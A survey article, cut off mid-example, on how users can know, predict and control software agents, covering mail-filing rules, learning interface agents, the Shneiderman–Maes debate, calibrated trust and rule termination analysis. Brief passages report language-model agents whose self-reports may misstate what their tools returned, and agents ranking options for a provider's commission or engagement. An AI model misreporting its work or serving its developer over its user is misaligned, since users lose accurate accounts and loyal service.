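# Transparency and predictability of software agents to the users they act for

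## What a user can know about an agent that acts for them

A software agent is a program that acts for a user without the user dictating each step. Some agents sort mail or run the heating, and newer ones book travel, buy groceries and write code. People are usually busy with something else while an agent works, so they depend on what they can find out about it before and after it acts. Transparency is how much they can find out, and predictability is whether they can say in advance what the agent will do. Researchers have argued since the 1990s over whether transparency brings predictability and whether written rules bring both.

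### Three types of agent

A rule-based agent follows explicit if-then rules that someone wrote. Take a mail agent with three of them:

1. Keep mail from the manager in the inbox.
2. Move mail with "invoice" in the subject to the Finance folder.
3. Archive mail that is still unread after 30 days.

Rules of the form "if this happens, do that" are called trigger-action rules and are common in home and office automation.

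A learning agent derives its behaviour from examples or feedback rather than from written rules. An example is a thermostat that works out a heating schedule from the household's adjustments. A learning agent could also learn the mail agent's job from examples.

A language-model agent is a learning agent that chooses its actions using a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who types a request to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with beach time and "some cool experiences", and has a fully paid trip within an hour. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, identify two differences from older agents. Language-model agents can use tools, which are other programs that search the web, send a message or run code, and they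 take in and produce open-ended language, whereas older agents mostly had well-structured inputs and outputs. Instructions to a language-model agent can look like rules, but how the model interprets them depends on its training, so it still counts as a learning agent.

### Four things to know, and how they come apart

A user might know how an agent decides, what it has done, what it will do next, and whose interests it serves and within what limits. A user can know any one of these without knowing the others.

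Consider someone who has read all three mail rules, which takes ten seconds. A friend writes with the subject "Forgot to invoice you, also are you free Saturday?" and the message goes to Finance. The user had bills in mind, but the rule matches a word. Or the user reads mail in a preview pane, the mail program goes on counting those messages as unread, and a month later they disappear into the archive. Nothing about the rules was hidden in either case. The user lacked knowledge of what mail would arrive and of how the program applies the word "unread". (A message from the manager about an invoice meets two rules at once, which is a difficulty of its own.)

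Research on automated planning has a more exact version of the same point. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer would expect given the agent's goal, and predictable if the observer can tell which plan the agent is carrying out. Suppose an agent must cross a grid to a known destination and several routes are equally short. All of these routes are explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the agent will take. Conversely, an agent may start with an odd detour that leaves only one way to continue. The observer can then predict the rest of its moves, even though the plan is not explicable.

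People also predict habits without knowing their cause. A household may not know how its thermostat works but still know that the heating comes on at six. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict from behaviour alone, assuming the agent picks the action that is best according to its internal model of the world. Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. Two different internal models fit everything an observer has seen. In both, A gives a good outcome for two patients in five and B for three in five, so the system prescribes B. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, B now succeeds for four in five of them and A for one in five. Under the other, A succeeds for four in five and B for two in five. An observer who has only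 seen the system prescribe B cannot tell whether it will keep doing so for these patients.

Bellot and colleagues prove a condition under which an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to rule out at least one action in a new situation. The condition is easier to meet when that situation was already common in the old data. Past behaviour is therefore a decent guide while circumstances stay familiar, but a user gets little warning before it stops being reliable.

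The best source for what an agent has done is a log, the record of its actions that the surrounding software keeps. A log entry may show that a message moved to Finance on Tuesday at 9:14, but not why it moved. Even a user who knows the agent's rules cannot list the messages it archived last month without a record. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that developers can build agents to record their activities automatically, which in some respects makes them easier to follow than human agents.

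A self-report, the agent's own account in words, is weaker evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) analyzes the sentence "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A user who believes it assumes that the agent queried the mail service, that the service returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes their subject lines and is not an inference from the text. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true, and the user would still read the same sentence.

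The remaining question is whose interests the agent serves and whose limits it works under. The trip to Bora Bora may be lovely, but the agent may still have ranked the hotel first because it pays the agent's provider a commission. Desai and Riedl compare the legal definition of "agent" with the one in the standard computer science textbook. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. In the textbook, a rational agent selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure. The textbook definition doesn't require that measure to be the user's, and Desai and Riedl find that current computer science lacks the legal duty of loyalty.

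A company that deploys a language-model agent usually gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that these instructions may be secret and may conflict with what the user asks for. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), long-term users of an assistant cannot reliably tell whether all its responses serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that sell on a user's behalf to buyers who may flatter them or press them for concessions the user never authorised.

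A user can know whose interests an agent serves and what limits it has without knowing what it will do. A person who writes a mail agent and runs it on their own computer knows that no company stands behind it, but can still lose a friend's message. A shopper who caps an agent's spending at $200 still doesn't know what it will buy.

### Transparency, predictability and control

Transparency is the extent to which a user can find out how an agent decides, what it has done and what it is about to do. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues distinguish this access from understanding in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, since an observer may be able to see information without understanding it. In *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, an agent reaches the lowest tier of transparency by showing how information flows through it, for example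 by displaying its own code and the system prompts of its models. An engineer would learn a great deal from this, but most ordinary users would learn nothing. Users combine such information with experience and guesswork to form a mental model, which is their own picture of how the agent works, whether right or wrong.

Predictability is how well a user can say in advance what the agent will do in a given situation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes it from reliability with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds 62.5% of the time. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so passengers can decide when to take the car. In the hardest cases, the failures fit no simple pattern, and the same success rate is much less useful to passengers. The paper also distinguishes prediction from explanation. When a delivery robot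 fails to bring a parcel, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether an engineer can explain it afterwards. For many tasks, it is enough to predict whether the agent will succeed and stay safe. The paper does not require users to predict every step, because people often turn to an agent for results they could not have produced themselves.

*LLMSat* (2024), a design for a language-model agent that operates a spacecraft, scores inspectability and predictability on separate scales. A system gets full marks for inspectability only if it displays its decisions with reasonable justification, and for predictability only if the operator can anticipate its decisions, including when something has gone wrong.

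Consistency is the degree to which an agent does the same thing when given the same task again, and it is narrower than predictability. Bansal and colleagues give two reasons why language-model agents lack it: the model's output is partly random, and even with the randomness turned off, the websites and files the agent works on change as it acts, so one run can differ from the last. Even a perfectly consistent agent can surprise its user, as the mail agent does when it puts the friend's message in Finance every time.

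Control is the user's power to set limits on an agent, stop it, correct it and undo what it did. How much of it a user has is partly a design choice, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues by describing five roles that the same agent could leave to its user:

| Role of the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan directly and can take over at any time |
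| Consultant | Comments, asks for changes and pauses the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | Answers when the agent is stuck or wants consent to a consequential action |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

An observer who can read an agent's complete log has transparency but almost no control. Control also depends on predictability, because a user who does not expect an action can only try to reverse it afterward, and a payment or a sent message may be irreversible. Oversight is the work of following an agent and stepping in when needed. People who have the power to step in may not do this work, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the concern that approvers will stop reading what they approve.

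### Calibrated trust

Trust is the user's willingness to rely on an agent when the outcome is uncertain. The most influential account of when that willingness is justified, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), predates language-model agents. Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, plant controllers, navigation aids and similar machinery, and treated trust as an attitude, distinct from the act of relying on a system. For example, a person may trust a system but not use it because they don't have time to switch it on.

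Lee and See's central idea is that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. When people trust a system beyond its capabilities, they misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads people to leave a capable system unused, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers. Trust can also differ between parts of a system, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, a user may rightly trust the mail agent's manager rule but distrust its invoice rule.

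Three kinds of information support calibrated trust. Performance covers what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process covers how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. These correspond fairly closely to knowing what an agent has done, how it decides and whose interests it serves. Lee and See include predictability, which concerns what the agent will do next, under performance, and say that people infer one kind of information from another. Trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile. Lee and See warn that making the information available will not by itself produce appropriate trust, because people have to be able to take it in.

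Lee and See cite experiments with simulated plants in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. These findings suggest that a user who knows the invoice rule catches friends' messages can check Finance now and then, while one who loses a message at random every few weeks may give up on the agent. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve people better than a superior one they cannot understand, though they leave the size of that trade-off to further research.

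Extending this account from pumps to personal software requires caution. Most of the experiments behind it took place in simplified simulations, and a pump's operator can normally assume that its designer wanted it to work. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that the profit motive will lead platform companies to build agents that favour the company, sometimes against the consumer's interests. If so, learning an agent's purpose might rightly lower a user's trust in it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which applies this line of research to a general-purpose agent, adds that users have to make a further judgement when an agent acts instead of only advising. When an agent sends an email, its user has to consider both whether the email was right and whether the agent should have sent one at all.

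### Kinds of evidence

No one method can establish all of this. Arguments about design give reasons to expect one type of agent to be easier to follow than another, but cannot show that it is. A formal proof can establish what a set of explicit rules will do in every case it covers, but not whether a person reading the rules would realize it. To learn that, researchers have to show people rules, explanations or plans and measure what they predict and when they intervene. Running an agent repeatedly on the same task shows how consistent it is and how often it follows its instructions, and comparing its self-reports with its logs shows whether it describes its work accurately. Observation and interviews show how people live with agents at home and at work, though these studies usually cover few people. A reported failure proves that something can go wrong, but not how often, because people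 rarely report uneventful use. Published documents show what developers disclose and what the law requires of them, but not whether the agents behave as described.

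## The argument over visible rules and learned behaviour

### Rules that users can read

In the 1980s researchers at MIT built Information Lens, a mail system in which people wrote if-then rules to file, forward or delete their messages. Crowston and Malone (1988), in *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work*, called its mail sorter a semiautonomous agent. It keeps processing messages while the user does something else, but its autonomy is only partial because the user can always inspect and change its rules, and it can refer a message to the user instead of handling it.

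Messages in Lens followed templates that gave the type of message, such as a request or a meeting announcement, and put details like the deadline in their own fields. A user could write a rule that moved requests with a deadline of today to an urgent folder. Such a rule checks for roughly what the user has in mind, unlike one that looks for the word "invoice", but it still depends on senders using the right template.

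Crowston and Malone based their view of control on agency theory, the part of economics that studies people who depend on others to act for them. Managers don't know everything their subordinates know and can't be sure of their loyalty, so they spend money on monitoring and incentives. A program has no interests of its own, so its user can match it to their own aims more precisely than a manager can match a subordinate, although a perfect match may not be worth achieving. Crowston and Malone also thought an agent should usually serve the person who uses it rather than an employer who wants to control that person. Lens users could write a rule that deleted all mail from their boss, and the designers relied on ordinary workplace incentives to stop them.

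All this lets users find out how an agent will sort their mail, but Crowston and Malone did not test whether users look or understand what they see. They thought agents were most suitable for routine messages, which people can foresee and write rules for.

One of Crowston and Malone's hypothetical agents shows that a user can read a rule without being able to predict the result. Say a buyer's agent may pay up to $9 and a seller asks for $12. A simple bargaining rule is to offer twice the limit minus the asking price, in this case $6. A seller who knew this rule could average $12 and $6 to discover the buyer's limit. Crowston and Malone therefore expected people to keep such rules secret, and suggested that some randomness might help. The buyer could then read every rule and still not know the next offer.

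Malone, Grant and Lai later summed up the case for visible rules in the maxim "glass boxes, not black boxes", which Erickson discusses in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*. The maxim means that users should be able to see and modify an agent's rules.

### The work of writing rules

In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) objected that having users write an agent's rules demands too much of them. Users have to notice that an agent could help, take the initiative to create one, use an abstract language to tell it what it needs to know, and update the rules as their habits change. For example, a rule that keeps the manager's mail in the inbox needs editing when the user gets a new manager.

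This objection is about effort and leaves open whether a written rule, once it exists, is easier to follow than learned behaviour. Maes and Kozierok also rejected the main alternative of the time, in which engineers supplied the agent with knowledge about the task and its users. That took a great deal of work, and the resulting agent could not adapt to one person's habits.

They proposed an agent that learns by watching its user. They expected it to work only where people do a lot of repetitive work and different people do it differently. Without repetition there is nothing to learn, and if everyone behaves alike, engineers may do better by building in the knowledge. The agent works like this:

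1. It stores each situation together with the action the user took. For mail, a situation is a set of features such as the sender, the people copied in, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied.
2. When a new message arrives, the agent calculates its distance from each stored situation. It compares the two feature by feature, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results. Two values of a feature count as similar if the user has tended to respond to them in the same way. A feature gets a large weight if its value in the new message has been a good guide to what the user did.
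3. The agent takes the N nearest situations (five, for example) and scores each action that occurs among them. The score is the sum of 1/d over the situations where the user took that action, where d is the distance. The agent predicts the action with the highest score.
4. It calculates how confident it is in the prediction.
5. It compares this confidence with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and records the action in a report. Below both, it does nothing.
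6. Once the user has approved or chosen an action, the agent adds the new case to its memory. When the memory is full, it deletes the oldest case.

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, use the same calculation in a calendar agent. The confidence value is:

confidence = [1 − (d_pred / n_pred) ÷ (d_other / n_other)] × (n_total / N)

Here d_pred is the distance to the nearest situation with the predicted action, and n_pred is how many of the N nearest situations have that action. The terms d_other and n_other are the same quantities for all other actions, and n_total is n_pred plus n_other. Only situations within a maximum distance count, n_other is at least 1, and a negative result becomes 0. The agent is therefore most confident when it has several close precedents for one action and few for any other.

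Users set the thresholds and can choose a different one for each action, so someone might let the agent file mail freely but require near certainty before it deletes any. The Lumière prototype, from which Microsoft developed its Office Assistant, gave users a similar "volume control" over when it offered help, according to *Making Agents Less Annoying*.

### One message, two folders

Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, give an example that this method handles badly. A user files mail from David Fleming in a David folder and mail with the subject "Hockey pool" in a Hockey folder. Then David Fleming sends a message with the subject "Hockey pool". The agent gives the sender a weight of 0.90, the subject 0.88, the people copied in 0.08 and the date 0.01. It finds these four nearest messages:

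| Stored message | Distance | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| David Fleming, "Habs" | 0.8714 | Filed under David |
| David Fleming, "Hi" | 0.8892 | Filed under David |
| Owen Barnhill, "Hockey pool" | 0.9086 | Filed under Hockey |
| S. Fillmore, "Hockey pool" | 0.9090 | Filed under Hockey |

The "Habs" message and the new one have the same sender and nobody copied in, so those features add nothing to the distance between them. The dates differ by 0.90 and the subjects by 0.98, so the distance is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.8714. The David folder scores 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892 = 2.272, and the Hockey folder scores 1/0.9086 + 1/0.9090 = 2.201.

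David wins narrowly. If N is four and all four messages are within the maximum distance, the confidence is 1 − (0.8714/2) ÷ (0.9086/2), or about 0.04. The agent would probably do nothing, so, as Fleming and Cohen point out, the user would have to notice and file the message by hand.

The result also depends on which messages are in memory. Suppose the agent had stored one more message from David Fleming, on an unrelated subject and at a distance of 0.89, and the weights stayed the same. That message would replace S. Fillmore's among the nearest four, and confidence would rise from 0.04 to about 0.68. If the user had set the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, the agent would now file the current message without asking. A user who understood every step of the calculation could still be unable to predict what the agent would do.

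Maes and Kozierok argued that stored examples make good explanations, because the agent can show the user an earlier message and point out how it resembles the new one. Here, showing the "Habs" message would explain why the agent considered the David folder, but not why it ranked Hockey lower. Fleming and Cohen propose a fuller explanation, in which the agent reports that the user filed 95% of David Fleming's messages under David and 100% of the "Hockey pool" messages under Hockey. These figures seem to favour Hockey, although David has the higher score, so even an accurate explanation can lead the user to expect the wrong action.

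Fleming and Cohen propose bringing written rules back. When two actions have similar scores, the agent asks the user which is right and proposes a rule, such as filing all "Hockey pool" messages under Hockey. The user can accept, edit or reject it. The agent checks its written rules before it uses what it has learned, and consults the user when two rules conflict. A "bother threshold" limits how often it interrupts. Fleming and Cohen expect a rule base that users can always inspect to improve their understanding, trust and sense of control, but they present this as a position, not a finding.

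Maes and Kozierok had already given users a way to instruct the agent directly. A user could make up a message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder. But Fleming and Cohen observe that the agent treated this invented message like any other past case. Real cases could outweigh it, so the user had no guarantee that the agent would follow the instruction.

### Does gradual learning help the user?

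Maes and Kozierok accepted Shneiderman's warning that users would feel a loss of control and understanding if an agent were sophisticated and autonomous from the start. But they argued that an agent that starts with few abilities and improves slowly gives the user time to learn how it makes decisions.

Some details of the design make the agent harder to predict. It recalculates its weights when the computer is idle, for example overnight, so it may treat the same kind of message differently the next morning. It also forgets old cases, including ones the user remembers well. Users might learn how it generally behaves but be unable to keep up with these changes.

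The published tests couldn't settle the matter because they involved no real users. Kozierok and Maes invented a research group with a professor, her director and six students, wrote a series of meeting requests and decided how each person would respond. Seven calendar agents then predicted the responses. They made fewer mistakes over time, and usually had high confidence in correct predictions and low confidence in wrong ones. This shows that the method can learn fairly consistent habits. Maes and Kozierok expected it to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent, and they had only just begun trying the calendar agent on colleagues.

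### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman, who had coined the term direct manipulation in 1982, was the best-known critic of agents like these. In direct manipulation, people point at visible objects, see the effect of each action immediately and can reverse it. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman (1997) argued that even occasional surprises from adaptive software discourage people from using it, because they have to stop and work out what changed, may not know how to change it back, and worry about what will change next. The software could ask permission first, but the question might be as disruptive as the change.

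He also asked who would be responsible when an agent failed. He wrote that advocates of agents usually avoided the question, and that their designs seldom let users monitor the agent's actions. He wanted users to accept responsibility for what their computers did, but that is hard to ask of people who could not have foreseen those actions.

Shneiderman favoured some forms of automation, including recorded sequences of actions, control panels and rules that people specify with pictures. He also mentioned scheduling software that runs when another process triggers it. Such software is effectively a rule-based agent, although it is not called one.

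Shneiderman's evidence that people avoid unpredictable systems included pilots who switch off automatic controls and owners of video recorders who doubt they can program them. The video recorder is an odd example, because it does what its owner programs it to do and the difficulty is in programming it. Pattie Maes used the same example against him in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), an exchange drawn from debates at two conferences. She asked how ordinary people would cope with ever more complicated software if they couldn't program a video recorder.

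Maes had several other replies:

- People delegate when they have too much to do, and some jobs they don't want to do at all. She would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine.
- Delegating means giving up some control, but not all of it. She doesn't know exactly how a mechanic fixes the car and doesn't mind, provided the result is satisfactory.
- Her agents worked on tasks where errors cost little, such as suggesting a web page that turns out to be uninteresting.
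- Users should take responsibility for their agents, as they do for other software they run.

Her point about low costs is her strongest, but it doesn't extend to an agent that spends thousands of dollars on a holiday. A mechanic is also not quite like a software agent, since a customer can ask a mechanic what was wrong and hold the garage to account for a bad repair.

Each of them gave some ground. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptation, which he could accept "below the table" if what users saw remained predictable. For example, a computer makes complicated decisions about where to put a saved file on the disk, but the file is always there when the user wants it. Car engines likewise adjust to temperature and fuel mixture without changing what happens when the driver presses the pedal.

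These examples work because the adaptation changes only how the machine produces a result. Shneiderman also had in mind collaborative filtering, which recommends things to people based on the tastes of others like them. There, the adaptation changes the recommendation itself. An agent that learns where to file mail also changes the result, since it chooses the folder, and users have to know which folder a message is in even if they can ignore how the disk stores it.

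Maes said that users must be able to understand and trust an agent and must never feel out of control. They should know its limitations and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman said that her slide on this could have been his own. By then, they disagreed more about whether a learning agent could provide understanding and control than about whether users need them.

The two positions also didn't correspond exactly to rules and learning. One of the systems Maes presented was Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents buy and sell for their users. A seller could instruct an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of a two-month period before lowering the price. Because these instructions are explicit, the seller can predict much of what the agent will do.

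An incident at one of the debates shows that a fixed mechanism that learns nothing can surprise people too. A colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all of them came out blurred. The colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame, which was usually a poster behind the speakers. One sentence of instruction would have prevented this. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among himself, for not explaining the camera, the colleague, for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer, for giving too little feedback.

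Exact prediction may be too strict a standard. People who insert a picture into a Word document often can't say where it will end up, but they use Word anyway. For complicated software, reasonable behaviour may matter more, and a program that adapts to its user could be easier to anticipate than one that doesn't. But someone who inserts a picture can see where it lands and move it straight away, while an agent's user usually isn't watching when it acts. David Fleming's message could reasonably go in either folder, but a user who looks in the wrong one still won't find it.

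### When seeing the mechanism may not help

Thomas Erickson, an interface designer at Apple, started with how people experience software that acts on its own. One Saturday evening, an energy management system at Apple turned off the lights on a father and his six-year-old daughter, as it did whenever the building was expected to be empty. The daughter asked who had turned out the lights. Her father said it was the computer, and she asked whether he had done it. After someone switched the lights back on, she told him to make the computer do it again, and he said it would in a few minutes.

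The father could predict the system but not control it, and his daughter could do neither. Erickson identifies three problems that any such software creates:

- Understanding. A tutoring program notices that a student learns best from diagrams and stops showing equations. The student may conclude that the program thinks they are stupid.
- Control. An undo button works well when people have just done something themselves. When the software made the change, they may not notice until much later, and may not know what to undo. The program may also describe the change in unfamiliar terms. Someone who wants the lights on the fourth floor back may not realise that they need to look for a "power subsystem".
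- Prediction. People form expectations about what the software will do, and these expectations affect how they use it.

His main example of the prediction problem is DowQuest, a commercial service for searching the full text of more than 350 news sources. Users typed a question in plain English, such as a request for news about an Alaskan volcano. DowQuest discarded the common words, searched for the rest and returned the 16 articles it ranked as most relevant using statistics. Users could then run a second search, the most powerful part of the service, by picking the good articles and asking for more like them.

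Because DowQuest accepted ordinary questions, new users generally assumed that it understood them. When the first list contained obviously irrelevant articles, a few decided that the service was no good and gave up. Others went on to the second search and found the articles they had just chosen at the top of the new list, because an article is most similar to itself. Some of these users concluded that there was nothing new to find and didn't read further down.

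Erickson uses this case to question the glass-box maxim. He accepts that showing users the rules can be valid, but thinks DowQuest's statistics were so complex that describing them would probably be futile or even harmful. Letting users adjust them, he thinks, would probably be disastrous. He suggests encouraging users to put up with poor early results, or giving them a "fictional" model that sets the right expectations without the full complexity.

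The observations come largely from an unpublished student project, and Erickson gives no figures for how many people made each mistake. They also support a more modest remedy than fiction, which is to tell users about an important consequence of a mechanism without explaining the whole of it. The users who stopped reading needed to know that their chosen articles would appear first and that new ones would follow, but they didn't need to know the statistics. A fictional model is likely to fail wherever it differs from the software, and users have no way to know where that is.

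Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, was also unconvinced by the available ways of instructing agents, whether by letting them watch, demonstrating a task or writing simple programs. Arranging events and payments depends on other people's actions at other times and places, and even professional programmers find that kind of coordination hard. He thought users would need a picture of the agent's actions that let them see what it had done, trace the steps and undo any they didn't want, and that expensive actions should require explicit permission.

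Norman also predicted that people would at first want to know everything an agent did for them, but that full reports would annoy them once they trusted it. They should therefore be able to reduce the reports without losing access to them, just as people like to be able to check their bank statements even though they rarely find a mistake. He was concerned with people's feeling of control, which can differ from the control they actually have. For example, someone who stops reading reports because nothing has gone wrong may still feel secure when something does go wrong.

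In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) added user autonomy to existing criteria for a good agent, such as competence, reliability and trust. They considered how an agent's design can promote or undermine that autonomy, and when limits on it are justified. Visible rules don't guarantee this kind of autonomy, since an employer could publish every rule of a company mail agent without letting anyone change them. Crowston and Malone had also worried that an agent could impose its designers' ideas about how people should work.

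### Claims that can be tested

Little of this argument rested on experiments with users, as Shneiderman complained at the end of the debate when he urged the audience to study real people doing real tasks. But the authors made several claims that researchers can check:

1. People who can read an agent's rules can predict what it will do. The case for glass boxes depends on this. Researchers can show people a set of rules and a situation and ask what will happen.
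2. Writing and maintaining rules is too much work for most users. Maes and Kozierok's objection predicts that people will write few rules, make mistakes in them and leave them unchanged when their habits change.
3. Past examples help people understand a learning agent. If so, people who have seen such explanations should be better at predicting the agent's next action, and not only more satisfied with it.
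4. Occasional surprises outweigh the benefits of adaptation. To test Shneiderman's claim, researchers have to vary how accurate a system is separately from how predictable it is.
5. Some mechanisms are so complex that describing them does no good. Erickson's doubt predicts that users given a full description will do no better, and perhaps worse, than users given a short account of what to expect.
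6. People want full reports at first and fewer later. Norman's forecast requires records of what the same users read and approve over weeks or months.

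## What can be proved about a set of explicit rules

Some facts about a rule-based agent follow from its rules alone. For example, a message from the manager with the subject "March invoice" matches two of the mail agent's rules. The manager rule keeps it in the inbox, and the invoice rule moves it to Finance. If the agent applies the manager rule and then the invoice rule, the message ends up in Finance. If it applies them in the opposite order, the message ends up in the inbox, provided the manager rule returns messages that have already been moved out.

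Suppose the user finds the manager's mail in Finance and adds a fourth rule: when mail from the manager arrives in Finance, move it to the inbox. If the invoice rule applies to every message that enters the inbox, the agent will move the message back and forth forever. If the invoice rule applies only to newly delivered mail, the agent will move the message to Finance, move it back to the inbox and stop. The user's rules are worded the same way in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the mail program defines a trigger.

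### Termination and confluence

Database researchers worked on both problems in the 1990s. An active database runs rules automatically when its data change, and the change that one rule makes can set off another. Baralis and Widom (1994), in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, define two properties that a set of rules may have:

- Termination: the rules always stop firing eventually, whatever the data and whatever change started them.
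- Confluence: the final state of the data never depends on the order in which the rules fire.

The three original mail rules are not confluent, and with the fourth they may not terminate. A set of rules can be confluent and always terminate but still be wrong for its user. For example, the friend's message about an invoice goes to Finance whatever order the rules run in, because only one rule matches it.

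Baralis and Widom use a bank as their example. Three of its rules are:

- Bad account: if an account has a balance below $500 and an interest rate above 0%, set the rate to 0%.
- Raise rate: if an account's rate is above 1% but below 2%, set it to 2%.
- San Francisco bonus: when the bank has more than 1,000 customers in San Francisco, add one percentage point to the rate of their accounts with more than $5,000 and a rate below 3%.

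A San Francisco customer has $6,000 earning 1.5% when the bank signs up its 1,001st customer in the city. If "raise rate" fires first, the rate goes to 2%, and the bonus then raises it to 3%. If the bonus fires first, the rate goes to 2.5%, which is too high for "raise rate" to apply. Neither rule specifies the order, which makes a difference of $30 a year to this customer.

A checker can show that a set of rules is confluent by testing the rules in pairs. Two rules commute if firing them in either order gives the same result and neither can trigger the other or cancel its trigger. Baralis and Widom prove that if every pair commutes, the whole set is confluent. This is because swapping adjacent rules can turn any firing order into any other without changing the result.

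Confluent rules can fail the test. For example, "bad account" can cancel the trigger of "raise rate", so the two rules don't commute. But an account with $300 at 1.5% ends at 0% whichever rule runs first, because "bad account" removes whatever "raise rate" added.

### The triggering graph

The usual test for termination comes from Aiken, Hellerstein and Widom, who developed it for the rule system of Starburst, an experimental IBM database. It is a static analysis, which examines the rules without running them. The test uses a triggering graph, with a point for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another wherever the first rule's action could trigger the second. If no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the rules terminate.

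This works because every firing is caused by either the original change or an earlier firing. A chain of causes follows the arrows, and in a graph without cycles it can't pass through the same rule twice. With 20 rules, no chain can be longer than 20 firings. Each firing makes a limited number of changes, so the process must end.

If the invoice rule covers every message that enters the inbox, the mail agent's graph has a cycle, because the invoice rule can trigger the new fourth rule, which can trigger the invoice rule again. These rules do loop, but a cycle alone doesn't prove that rules will loop, because an arrow means only that one rule might trigger another.

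A simple comparison of the rules "bad account" and "raise rate" gives a false alarm. Both rules read and change the interest rate, so the comparison draws an arrow from each to the other. But "bad account" always sets the rate to 0%, and "raise rate" applies only between 1% and 2%, so "bad account" cannot trigger "raise rate". Baralis and Widom's method uses the actual conditions and values to remove the arrow from "bad account" to "raise rate" and prove that the pair terminates.

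Other rules do go round a cycle, but only a few times. Lee and Ling's *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (1999) gives the example of a rule that triggers itself. Whenever a pair of numbers (X, Y) is added to a table and X is 1, the rule adds (Y, 0). Adding (1, 1) leads to (1, 0), which leads to (0, 0), and the rule stops because X is no longer 1. Their method combines the conditions that must hold for the rules to go round a cycle once, twice and so on. If the conditions for two rounds can be true together but those for three contradict each other, the cycle runs at most twice.

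Lee and Ling describe two rules that can trigger each other forever. One raises an employee's salary whenever their allowance goes up. The other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whenever their salary goes up. A raise for an accountant therefore sets off an endless series of raises, while a raise for an engineer does not.

Sometimes a person can't tell from the rules alone whether they will stop running, because that depends on the data. Another of Lee and Ling's rules gives a manager the same raise as any employee who reports to them. Each raise can trigger the rule again for the next manager up, and in an ordinary company the raises stop at the top. But if a clerical error lists two people as each other's manager, the raises never stop.

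Banning cycles would be too strict because many useful rules repeat until some condition holds, as Debray and Hickey point out in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*. Commercial databases have used a cruder method, a fixed limit on how many times rules can trigger one another. This guarantees termination, but *A dynamic approach to termination analysis for active database rules* notes that it can stop a correct run before it finishes.

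### Why no checker can settle every case

Lee and Ling's method can prove that some sets of rules terminate, but it can't give an answer for every set, because termination is undecidable in general. This means that no program can correctly determine whether any given set of rules terminates in all cases.

Alan Turing used the same argument for computer programs in 1936. Rules that can keep adding records to a database, with no fixed limit, can carry out any computation. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a set of rules eventually stops. They could then write a set of rules that runs the checker on itself, loops forever if the answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it loops. The checker would be wrong in either case, so it cannot be perfect.

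This result need not hold for simpler rules. In *Decidability and Undecidability Results for the Termination Problem of Active Database Rules*, Bailey, Dong and Ramamohanarao (1998) restricted what rules can do to look for the line between decidable and undecidable termination. In one family of rule languages they studied, rules can read any table but update only tables with a single column. Within each family, they found languages close to the line.

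A home is simpler still if each device has a fixed number of settings. A checker could in principle go through every combination and follow the rules from each one, though the number of combinations is an obstacle.

### How interactions multiply

A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 rules make 3 pairs and 30 rules make 435. A computer can check that many in moments, but checking pairs isn't enough to answer some questions.

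Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Knox*, study home routines, which are short lists of commands that run when something triggers them. One of their examples has three routines:

- At 8 p.m., turn on the outdoor camera, lock the door and turn on the porch light.
- At 1 a.m., turn off the porch light.
- After ten minutes without motion, turn off the floodlight.

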